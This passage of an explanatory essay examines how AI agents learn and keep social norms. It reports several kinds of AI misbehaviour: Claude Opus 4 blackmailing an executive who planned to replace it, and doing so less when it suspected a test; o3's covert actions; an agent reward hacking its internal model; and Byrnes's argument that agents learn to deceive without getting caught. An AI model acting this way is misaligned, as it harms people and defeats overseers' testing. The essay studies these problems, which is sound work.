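To see how the language models learned, the researchers used a model as a judge to compare each written belief with the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. Beliefs improved most after a model broke a norm itself and less after another character broke one. They barely changed when the model watched other characters comply.

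In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty. Every violation in this café brings a penalty, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the belief. The model revised it only when it received a penalty itself.

Most human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. This fits Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers feel pressure to conform when they see a group sanction someone else.

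The models' weakness may come partly from what their memory recorded. It showed whether the newcomer had received a penalty at each recent step, and kept up to five of the newcomer's older penalties. Other characters' penalties appeared in the picture of the café for one step, and the researchers' description of the memory mentions those characters' positions but not their penalties. A person who had to forget other people's mistakes that quickly might also learn mostly from their own.

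The models also invented rules. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final belief, and 43% of its rules had no basis in the norm or the instructions. For one norm about queueing, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to avoid. Extra rules like these don't affect the test result unless they stop the newcomer from finishing its task, so a model can pass while misunderstanding what the group requires.

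### Training a small model on norms

Li and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 33 of the norms, using short exercises with a clear right answer. They tested it on the other 17, which were variations on the same four kinds. The table shows accuracy on similar exercises about new norms, and success when the model had to learn a new norm in the café.

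| Exercise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 17% | 47% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 26% | 56% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another character's action breaks the norm | 53% | 80% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge others | 40% | 70% | 13.7% |

The untrained model never succeeded in the café, while the best trained version succeeded in 7 of 51 tests (13.7%). That version first learned to imitate other models' successful runs, then trained on both exercises. Another version started with the same imitation step but then trained only to choose actions, and it reached 2.0%. Combining the two exercises therefore probably helped, but these numbers are very small.

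After training, the model was much better at the exercises but not much better at joining a group. Its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched other characters or saw them receive penalties. Each exercise contained a history and one question about it, whereas in the café the model had to notice without a prompt that something was worth explaining.

### Copying quirks in a debate

In *Reading the Room*, three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them share a hidden norm, such as putting a lightning symbol in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the third model, a newcomer, breaks the norm in a message, the others sanction it by replying only "No response." The newcomer is a small model that answers more questions correctly when it can see the others' reasoning, so it benefits from learning the norm.

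The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more over 50 questions. A memory of past debates was not enough for it to learn, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, so they added a second model that edits the newcomer's messages before they are sent. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for each of the other two editors.

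Whether the system followed a norm depended as much on the norm's wording as on its logic. When the norm was to begin every message with the invented word "gramblix", one version of the system complied 62% of the time, but it complied only 1.6% of the time when the word was "zorbax". If it had learned the general idea of a required opening word, it should have done about equally well with both.

The researchers then gave individual members of the group harmless quirks, such as adding a star or using the word "side". Nobody punished the newcomer for leaving these out. The systems that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one debate where the norm required a lightning symbol, the editor decided that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

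Copying a quirk can be a sensible precaution when it has no downside, as with the colleague who taps each cup before washing it. To give copying a downside, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the group long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and its editor knew the limit. A system that could tell the norm from the quirks would have dropped the sonnet and kept the lightning symbol.

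Instead, the newcomers gave fewer correct answers and followed the norm less often. Both measures fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editor. The drop was especially large for the systems that had copied the most quirks earlier, so the researchers infer that these systems were still copying.

The simplest editor's copying of a star is weak evidence of over-imitation, because its instructions were to make messages consistent with the patterns in past conversations. Two other editors had instructions to infer the group's norm, one by comparing accepted messages with rejected ones and the other by reasoning about what the group expected. They copied fewer quirks, but the copying that remained is stronger evidence of over-imitation because their task was to identify the norm. In one debate where the norm required a star, the editor that compared messages concluded that the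 rule was to write "velmish".

### How far the two results conflict

A similar check in NormGym had a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave every other character the same irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still solved six perfectly. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door, and in one of them it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

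In the debates, the researchers counted copied quirks, but in the café they counted tasks completed without a violation. A newcomer that copied the pauses in the café would arrive later but could still pass. The six perfect results therefore show that the habit did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from learning the norm, but not that the model ignored the habit. Its written beliefs are better evidence on that point, since it never named the habit itself as the norm.

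The choice of norms also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already solved all eight, which probably helped it identify what to look for. A misleading habit is likely to do the most harm when a newcomer is uncertain, as the model was about many of the other 42 norms. None of the eight concerned queues, the kind of norm that was hardest for it.

Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at this than the debate systems, which used much weaker models for every test involving quirks. The sanctions were also easier to interpret in the café, where the red X appears as soon as the newcomer makes a forbidden move, whereas "No response." follows a whole message, any part of which could be at fault.

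A newcomer to the debate could find out whether the star matters by sending a message with the lightning symbol but no star. A system that copies everything never runs this test, so every reply it receives seems to confirm all its rules at once. It could also learn from the other members that a quirk is optional, since those without it still take part in the debate.

In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) found that how often models apologised or changed course after a sanction depended on the model and the kind of sanction. They placed six models in simulated group chats with unstated norms, such as answering bad news with a dark joke. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed course after 84% of sanctions, compared with 58% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across the six models, the rate was 80% when someone criticised the behaviour directly and 61% when someone mocked it.

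The models' own habits also made some norms harder to follow. They complied with a norm of informal address 99% of the time, but with a norm of formal address only 64%.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break a norm less often after their first mistake if they had seen more examples of it beforehand (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no clear pattern. This suggests strong models can learn by watching, contrary to what Li and colleagues found. But an easy norm would produce the same pattern without learning, because a model would first break it late, after seeing many examples, and then rarely break it again.

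An agent may also notice a sanction and carry on regardless. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of Grok agents in which one character received 54 of 57 sanctions and kept offending. However, that character had been instructed to create conflict.

The two results could both be true because they rest on different measurements and different norms. It remains unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol did better more because it is a stronger model or because the sanction was clearer. Running it in the debate with the same quirks and word limit would test this directly.

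### Inferring rules explicitly

Leibo and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning agents have difficulty learning norms by watching others, because an agent that earns points only from its own actions gains nothing directly from someone else's punishment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) addressed this by letting every agent see every sanction. Each agent trained a classifier to predict whether the group would approve of a behaviour, and had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproved of. Groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding, but the classifier gave them only a sense of approval or disapproval, not a rule they could state.

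*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes an agent that reasons about rules directly. The agent starts with a list of possible rules and gives each a low probability. When it sees someone act, it compares how likely that action would be if everyone knew and cared about a given rule with how likely it would be without the rule. It then multiplies the rule's odds by the ratio of these two likelihoods, following Bayes' theorem.

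The agent assumes that people usually choose what is best for them, with some randomness. The probability that someone takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value to that person after subtracting any penalty for breaking a rule. An action that goes against a person's interests is therefore evidence that they are following a rule.

Suppose a newcomer to the office kitchen thinks there is a 5% chance that a norm requires people to wash their cups. Leaving a cup is again worth 1 point and washing it 0. Without a norm, the probability that a colleague washes their cup is e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹), or 27%. If a norm makes leaving a cup 3 points worse, the probability is e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²), or 88%. Each time the newcomer sees a colleague wash a cup, their odds that the norm exists are therefore multiplied by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3.

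| What the newcomer sees | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| 1 washed cup | 15% |
| 3 washed cups | 65% |
| 5 washed cups | 95% |
| 5 washed cups, then 1 left in the sink | 76% |

Oldenburg and Tan tested their agent in a simulated world where characters pick apples and keep a river clean. Three experienced characters followed five norms, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. The agent considered 68 possible rules and accepted any it judged at least 95% likely to be a norm. After watching for 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average. Model-free methods, which adjust behaviour from rewards without building a model of the world, take millions of steps to learn norms.

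The comparison favors the Bayesian agent because its designers gave it the list of possible rules, a model of how the world works and a strong preference for complying, whereas a model-free agent has to learn everything from reward. The Bayesian agent also needs more computation for each decision.

It also learned too many rules. Only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, so it believed in roughly 13 when there were five. Some of the false rules were near-copies of real ones with a different number. Others covered situations that never happened. For example, the agent decided that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also doubted a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaners, because the farmers had trouble catching up with them to pay.

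In another experiment, three learners started with no norms and watched one another. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, which gave the others evidence for those rules. Chance regularities in their behavior became norms that all three believed in, many of which served no purpose.

This method depends on most people complying with the norm. In the office, 70 of the 100 people leave their cups in the sink, and each cup left there multiplies the agent's odds that a norm exists by about 0.16. The agent would soon conclude that there was no norm, although 95 people think everyone should wash up. But if everyone tapped each cup twice before washing it, the agent would probably infer a norm, because tapping takes effort and doesn't benefit the person doing it.

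Sanctions could correct both mistakes. Oldenburg and Tan left them out of their experiments but note that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to follow it. Suppose colleagues frown at half of all violations when there is a norm, and at 2% of the same actions when there isn't. One frown at a dirty cup would then multiply the odds of a norm by 25, raising its probability from 5% to 57%. If the newcomer was 95% sure that tapping was a norm but then left ten cups untapped without seeing a frown, that probability would fall to about 2%.

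Oldenburg and Tan also suggest that language models could supply the list of possible rules. A program could then track how well each rule fits what people do. This might suit the models in NormGym, which proposed plenty of rules but were slow to abandon the wrong ones.

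## Keeping a norm when the reward stops

An agent that has worked out what a group expects may still stop complying once nobody rewards or punishes it. This is likely if the agent keeps learning, because reinforcement learning adjusts it to whatever reward it now receives. Some researchers have therefore given agents an internal reward that stands in for other people's reactions. Language model developers have also tried teaching a model why some conduct is better than other conduct.

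### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models a child who learns from a caregiver's approval. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three blocks in its way. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves, and the agent keeps learning alone.

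An ordinary agent soon stops going to the green square once the caregiver has gone. While the caregiver is there, the agent loses 0.225 points on a five-step trip and earns 0.4, for a net gain of 0.175. Without the caregiver, it only loses the 0.225, so it does better by staying where it is.

To prevent this, the researchers added a second network, which they call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. After the caregiver leaves, its predictions replace the missing reward. The agent's utility at each step is

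U = Re + P·Rs + (1 − P)·Ri,

where Re is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of moving), Rs is the caregiver's reward and Ri is the internal one. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

In the office kitchen, the caregiver might be a manager who thanks the agent for every cup it cleans. If the manager changed jobs, the internal model would keep rewarding the agent for cleaning cups.

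Stopping all learning when the caregiver leaves would be a simpler way to preserve the norm, but the agent could then no longer improve. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested how much this matters by training agents on grids with one block and then moving them to grids with five. Agents that had stopped learning coped with some of the new grids. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did better, and came close to agents that still had the real caregiver. With only ten runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest gap between these last two groups.

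The internal model probably transfers well because its task is easier than the policy's. To cross an unfamiliar grid, the policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right, whereas the internal model only has to evaluate one move at a time. If the agent can still recognise success, it can practise until it finds a new route.

### When the internal reward is wrong

The internal model has to be accurate, because the agent will exploit its mistakes. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while the number of goals it reached fell. The agent was collecting internal reward by going round in loops, a form of reward hacking that exploited its own copy of the caregiver's values.

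The internal model also depends on what the caregiver rewards. In another experiment, a boulder blocked a second character's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that character reached its goal. The agent learned to move the boulder and kept doing so on new grids after the caregiver had gone, whereas an agent without the internal model stopped helping.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a human caregiver might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. Their agent would then learn to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone. Similarly, a kitchen agent that was thanked each time it washed something could end up washing clean cups.

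More feedback makes the internal model more accurate, but it takes up the caregiver's time. The researchers suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more piece of feedback no longer justifies the time it takes. For an agent that will work among people, that benefit should include preventing the harm that a faulty internal reward could do later.

In these experiments, the agent showed two of the signs of internalisation: it kept to its standard when sanctions stopped, and it acted correctly in new cases. The experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent would behave when its inputs suggest that nobody can see it. The internal model received no information about whether the caregiver was watching, so it could not have learned a rule like "only when watched". A language model can often infer from its situation whether anyone is likely to check. The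 agent also never had to keep its standard when doing so meant giving up more than in training, or to notice that the standard had changed.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their internal model to the reward model that chatbot developers train on people's ratings of the chatbot's answers. But developers normally use the reward model only during training, so it does not keep correcting the chatbot once people are using it.

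### Agents that earn points for punishing

A norm depends on the reactions of a whole group rather than the approval of a single caregiver. Vinitsky and colleagues designed agents that learn to predict their group's sanctions. These agents also have an internal reward, but they receive it for enforcing the norm, not for keeping it.

An agent that punishes another gains α points if its classifier's estimate of the group's disapproval is at least 0.5, and loses β points if the estimate is lower. In most of the experiments, β was twice α. An agent that punishes nobody gets no internal reward. Agents comply with the norm only to avoid punishment. An agent freezes for 25 steps when first hit, and if it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while.

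The classifier's training gives the same total weight to punished and unpunished cases, so an estimate above 0.5 means the group punishes this conduct more often than average, even if it does so rarely. Suppose people in the office frown at 3% of dirty cups and 1% of clean ones, and 70% of cups are dirty. The average rate is 2.4%, so an ideal classifier would estimate 0.56 for a dirty cup and 0.29 for a clean one. An agent of this kind would earn points for frowning at every dirty cup it saw. Others would learn from its frowns, so a slight tendency would soon become a firm norm.

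The researchers saw this bandwagon effect in two games. In one, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of each colour grow faster when there are more of that colour, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. All of them have more incentive to eat than to plant. Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been planting and which colour.

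Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to agreeing on a colour than ordinary agents did, and they earned more on average, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The number of punishments was about the same, so the improvement came from whom the agents punished. In the other game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, groups with the classifier also did better, although they punished one another more.

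The method does not ensure that the group settles on a good norm. Some groups came to enforce planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, because a few agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who did not work.

### Why the judge has to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues froze each classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. They could not establish why, but suggested two explanations. Once everyone complies, the classifier no longer receives examples of violations and may lose the ability to recognise them. Alternatively, agents may still punish cooperative neighbours at random for a while, and the classifier may learn to label this as acceptable.

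The first explanation would matter well beyond this game, because when everyone keeps a norm there are no sanctions to learn from, and an agent that learns only from recent sanctions could lose the norm. But freezing the classifier also has a drawback. After the office bought a dishwasher, an agent with a frozen classifier would still disapprove of people who did not wash their cups by hand.

These agents clearly showed one sign of internalisation by sanctioning others who broke the norm. But people who accept a rule in H. L. A. Hart's sense also apply it to themselves, whereas these agents' own compliance depended on the threat of punishment. The researchers never removed punishment to see whether the agents would keep complying. Each agent's colour also showed the others what it had been doing, so agents had little chance to break the norm in secret.

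### Approval reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people keep norms in private because their brains reward them for it. His *Social drives 2* (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system with built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Another of these, which he calls approval reward, makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire feel good about us or what we are doing, and unpleasant when they feel bad about either.

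Imagining such a reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward. Byrnes suspects that most people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and that we call the resulting feeling pride. Someone who washes a cup in an empty office might get a little pleasure from imagining a colleague's approval.

In Herbert Kelman's terms, this seems closer to identification than to internalisation, because it depends on having a relationship in mind. If people imagine an audience that often, the difference may have little effect on their conduct, but it would still affect which norms they keep. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds tend to copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, so an agent with this drive would need to admire the right people.

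Byrnes is confident that approval reward makes people at least slightly reluctant to break a norm even when they know nobody will find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider cannot escape does not immediately remove the anxiety. But he also lists reasons to expect people to break norms when they are sure of getting away with it, and he is confident only about the short term.

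One reader objected that approval could sustain enforcement but not start it, because nobody would expect to win approval by punishing dishonesty unless people already punished what they disliked. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary anger at someone who gets in one's way. Once people learn that anger shows what a person values, they can punish a liar to show that they value honesty. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the problem by building the motive to punish into their agents.

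### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) explains why this might matter for future AI that learns as the brain does. Most reinforcement learning rewards depend only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. Like Baum and colleagues, Byrnes argues that such an agent can learn that it can gain reward by breaking rules unnoticed. He adds that it may start with small violations and move on to much larger ones.

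People do not usually learn this lesson so thoroughly. In Byrnes's thought experiment, a supernatural being offers someone a secret button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, far beyond the reach of any human, and get the person's spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would know, but most people would still refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. The reward depends on what the person is thinking, so secrecy does not remove it.

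Byrnes adds that the brain seems to update its sense of other people's feelings mainly when they are physically present. If it also updated when they were absent, a person who got away with harming an absent friend might gradually stop caring about absent friends. Limiting updates in this way is similar to freezing the classifier in the berry game. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal model also learned only from rewards the caregiver had actually given.

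An agent that keeps adjusting its desires to fit a reward will eventually exploit the reward's flaws, but an agent that stops adjusting them has to apply old concepts to situations its training never covered. A person who is unsure whether something new is helpful can consult their own feelings about it. An agent that has only learned the word "helpful" may apply it in ways that people would find absurd. Byrnes does not claim to have solved this problem of extending old concepts to new situations.

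### Fooling or changing the source of approval

An agent that wants approval may find easier ways to get it than behaving well. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for positive human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force them to give it. In a milder case, an agent might hide the dirty cups before its colleagues arrived, or persuade them not to mind a full sink.

People do milder versions of this. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes attributes norm-following to approval reward, but also sugar-coating, sycophancy and fights over credit. People drift away from friends who disapprove of them, and powerful people surround themselves with flatterers. An AI system able to influence many people at once could do much more to choose or change its audience.

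Deception may also be easier to learn than honesty. Byrnes expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people visibly react when they catch someone misleading them. An imagined audience should offer some protection, since it is hard to deceive an observer who knows everything you know. But this works only if the agent keeps judging accurately what its audience would think. The agent can gain by imagining an audience that is easily pleased.

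Byrnes's argument relies on a brain circuit that he has proposed but neuroscientists have not identified. His account of norm-following in people is plausible, but it does not show that the same drive would work in a machine that did not grow up among people. Nobody has yet shown that an agent with approval reward displays any of the signs of internalisation.

Designers may not need to copy human drives so closely. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in situations it actually encounters and where it could do serious harm. A kitchen agent that would not lie might be safe without anything like pride. The essay accepts that an AI that also has long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its other motives did not rule out.

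### Teaching a language model reasons and character

The AI company Anthropic has tried to give its Claude models a character by describing it to them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants, and the company uses it in training. Its contributors include several Claude models. According to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026), an earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and limits. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new one is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

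In May 2026, Anthropic published experiments comparing this approach with training on examples. The researchers wanted to reduce what they call agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful, such as blackmailing someone, to achieve a goal. They first trained the model on situations that resembled the test, which improved its results on the test but not on a separate set of automated checks. They consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

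Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, had the same weakness. It had trained on invented situations designed to tempt it, and its rate of blackmail in tests was close to zero. But Anthropic found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training.

Other training material worked better, although it looked nothing like the tests. It included documents about the constitution, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advised a user who faced an ethical problem. Training on both constitutional documents and stories cut agentic misalignment by more than a factor of three. Anthropic concluded that examples of good behaviour are often not enough. It reported its best results from teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others or from giving it a fuller description of its character.

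It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its answers in boxes, adding even an irrelevant sentence helped the habit spread to other subjects. Anthropic's documents and stories also differ from ordinary examples in length, style and variety, any of which might help a model generalise.

Anthropic also tested whether the effects survive later reinforcement learning, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested what happens after the caregiver leaves. According to a summary by the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), the researchers trained several versions of a small Claude model on different data, then put them all through reinforcement learning. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead on all three measures: agentic misalignment, agreement with the constitution and a general automated assessment.

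This is encouraging, but the reward in that experiment came from tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it did not conflict with the character that earlier training had produced. A harder test would reward the model for something the constitution forbids. The experiment also showed only that one version stayed ahead of another, which can happen while both get worse.

### Models that suspect a test

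All these measurements come from tests, and a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace it, and let it discover that the executive was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

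That comparison does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the model sorted the runs itself. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research provided stronger evidence the same year. They trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training, the model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited this reasoning to state that the model was in a test, and more common when they edited it to state that it was not.

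Training can therefore improve a test score just by making a model more likely to suspect a test. Suppose a model blackmails people at the rates found for Claude Opus 4, which are 6.5% when it suspects a test and 55.1% when it takes the situation to be real. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, its overall rate is 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 16%. If training raises that share to 95% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to about 9%, but the model is still just as likely to blackmail people when it takes the situation to be real.

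This explanation fits the training on test-like situations better than the training on documents and stories. A model that has practised on invented temptations may learn to recognise them, which would explain why it improved on the test and not elsewhere. Documents about the constitution contain no such practice, but they do describe what Anthropic hopes to see, so they could also help the model work out what an Anthropic test would reward.

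Researchers could narrow this down by reporting results separately for runs in which the model does and does not suspect a test, and by altering the suspicion directly, as OpenAI and Apollo did. A model can suspect a test without writing this down, so its stated reasoning is an incomplete guide.

Training on reasons and character has better evidence of carrying over to unfamiliar social situations than any other mechanism tried so far. It also seems to help when good conduct has a downside for the model. For example, a model that refuses to blackmail the executive may be replaced. Anthropic's published results do not show that the improvement is as large when the model is sure that nobody is testing it.

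## When a machine should not do what a person would

Even if designers could train an agent to keep a group's norms when it was sure that nobody was testing it, they would still have to decide whether it should act as a person would. The three main objections to this aim are that people break their own rules, that some acts mean something different when a machine performs them, and that a machine that passes for a person deceives those it deals with.

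### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla released driving software that could roll through a stop sign, as many drivers do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the conditions. The owner had to switch the feature on. The car had to be travelling at less than 5.6 mph towards a junction where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be good, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

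Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, it nevertheless recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

A careful driver might defend rolling through a stop sign if she does it only when it is safe. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a San Francisco resident who does this herself but did not entirely trust a driverless car to judge the risk.

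It makes sense to require self-driving cars to obey stop signs more strictly than people do, even though 50,000 cars that roll through them are no more dangerous than 50,000 equally careful people who do the same. People's misjudgments vary, but a software fault, such as missing cyclists in low sun, could affect every car that runs the software. A company can also correct all its cars with one update, which nobody can do with drivers. The case for strictness is stronger because a full stop takes only a few seconds.

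### When politeness holds up traffic

Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem. Bindley reports that they used to let any other driver go first at a four-way stop. Waymo then made them "confidently assertive" because, according to product manager Chris Ludwick, passive cars disrupt busy traffic.

People have since seen Waymo's cars change lanes without signalling and accelerate as soon as a pedestrian has passed in front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn, and a human operator apologised through the car's speaker. Bindley says in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymo told her it had not set out to make its cars bend the rules.

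Ludwick points out that road rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. If a delivery truck blocks the lane, a person would cross the line to get around it, and Waymo's cars now do too.

Most people would probably defend going round the truck, but few would say that drivers should change lanes without signalling. Records of driving contain both behaviours, so designers also need to know which exceptions people approve of, or which ones serve the purpose of the rules.

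### Waymo's cars leave the freeway

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and regulators found that Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

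Nobody was hurt in the recent incidents, and over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. They would easily pass the standard Diamantis proposes, which compares injury rates. But the regulators were judging how the cars behaved in particular situations, and a low average crash rate is weak evidence that the cars will drive safely around a road crew.

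Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans, and that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He also warned that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its past record may not apply to the cars now on the road.

These incidents should not be blamed on copying people, because the cars failed at something people usually do well. Most drivers would recognise a line of patrol cars holding back traffic and stay behind it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall later that month over closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. There, a driver may have to ignore the usual signs and follow a person's instructions. The reports do not show whether the more assertive driving contributed.

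### Half an hour of human driving

The best reply to the first objection is that other drivers find it hard to predict a car that ignores human custom, even if it obeys every written rule. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by keeping driving agents close to human data. An early example is *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), which also warns that records of human driving may contain undesirable actions. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps agents close to a large pretrained model of human drivers.

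*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines how little human data agents need to drive like people. The agents earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. They practised with copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. One group trained on this reward alone, while others also had a KL penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human driving.

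The researchers then had every agent drive one car in each of 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, where the other road users repeated what they had done in real life. The table also includes an agent trained mainly by imitation. The realism score measures how closely the driving resembles the recordings.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
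| Self-play with human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Mainly imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds and made the remaining ones less severe. Among agents trained only by self-play, 23% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2% among agents anchored to the human data. The anchored agents kept a greater distance from other cars, cut in less often and gave way at junctions. They took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the self-play agents.

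Human data made some results worse. The anchored agent left the road more often, and with only ten minutes of data, the total number of collisions rose. The agent trained mainly by imitation drove most like the recordings but caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored one.

These tests took place in simulation, and the recorded drivers could not react to the agent. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. The data used for cloning came only from cars carrying Waymo's recording equipment, because their tracks were usually the best. Those cars may have driven more carefully than average.

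The reward penalised crashes but not breaches of traffic law, so it gave the agent no reason to stop at an empty junction if the drivers in the data rolled through. An anchor can teach a car when to yield and how fast to go, but designers still have to add the traffic rules that people break without crashing.

### "I have been through that too"

Some acts are fine for a person but wrong for a machine, even if the machine performs them perfectly. If a friend is getting divorced, "I have been through that too" can be a kind thing to say, because it tells the friend that the speaker knows what divorce is like and got through it. A language model has never been married, so the same sentence from a model is false. An office robot that told a tired colleague it was exhausted too would also be making a false claim, though a less serious one.

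Statements about present feelings are harder to assess because people disagree about whether a model could have any. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) set that question aside and trained five small models to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness.

They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and used 90 for training. An unmodified copy of the same model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested an inner life, and this score was the reward. The judge was told to ignore logical consistency and whether the speaker was an AI, so the reward did not depend on whether an answer was true.

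For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of each model with the reward reversed. They asked both versions of one model whether they felt anxious that their existence would end. The version trained to express feelings answered that it did, and described awareness of mortality as "a fundamental part of being human". The version trained with the reversed reward answered that it was an AI and had no emotions. When the researchers asked the models trained to express feelings whether they were human, the models still answered that they were AI.

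The twins started from the same model and gave opposite answers because their rewards had opposite signs. Their answers are evidence of how the researchers trained them, not of what either model feels. A user who takes such an answer as a sincere report would be assuming something the researchers never checked during training.

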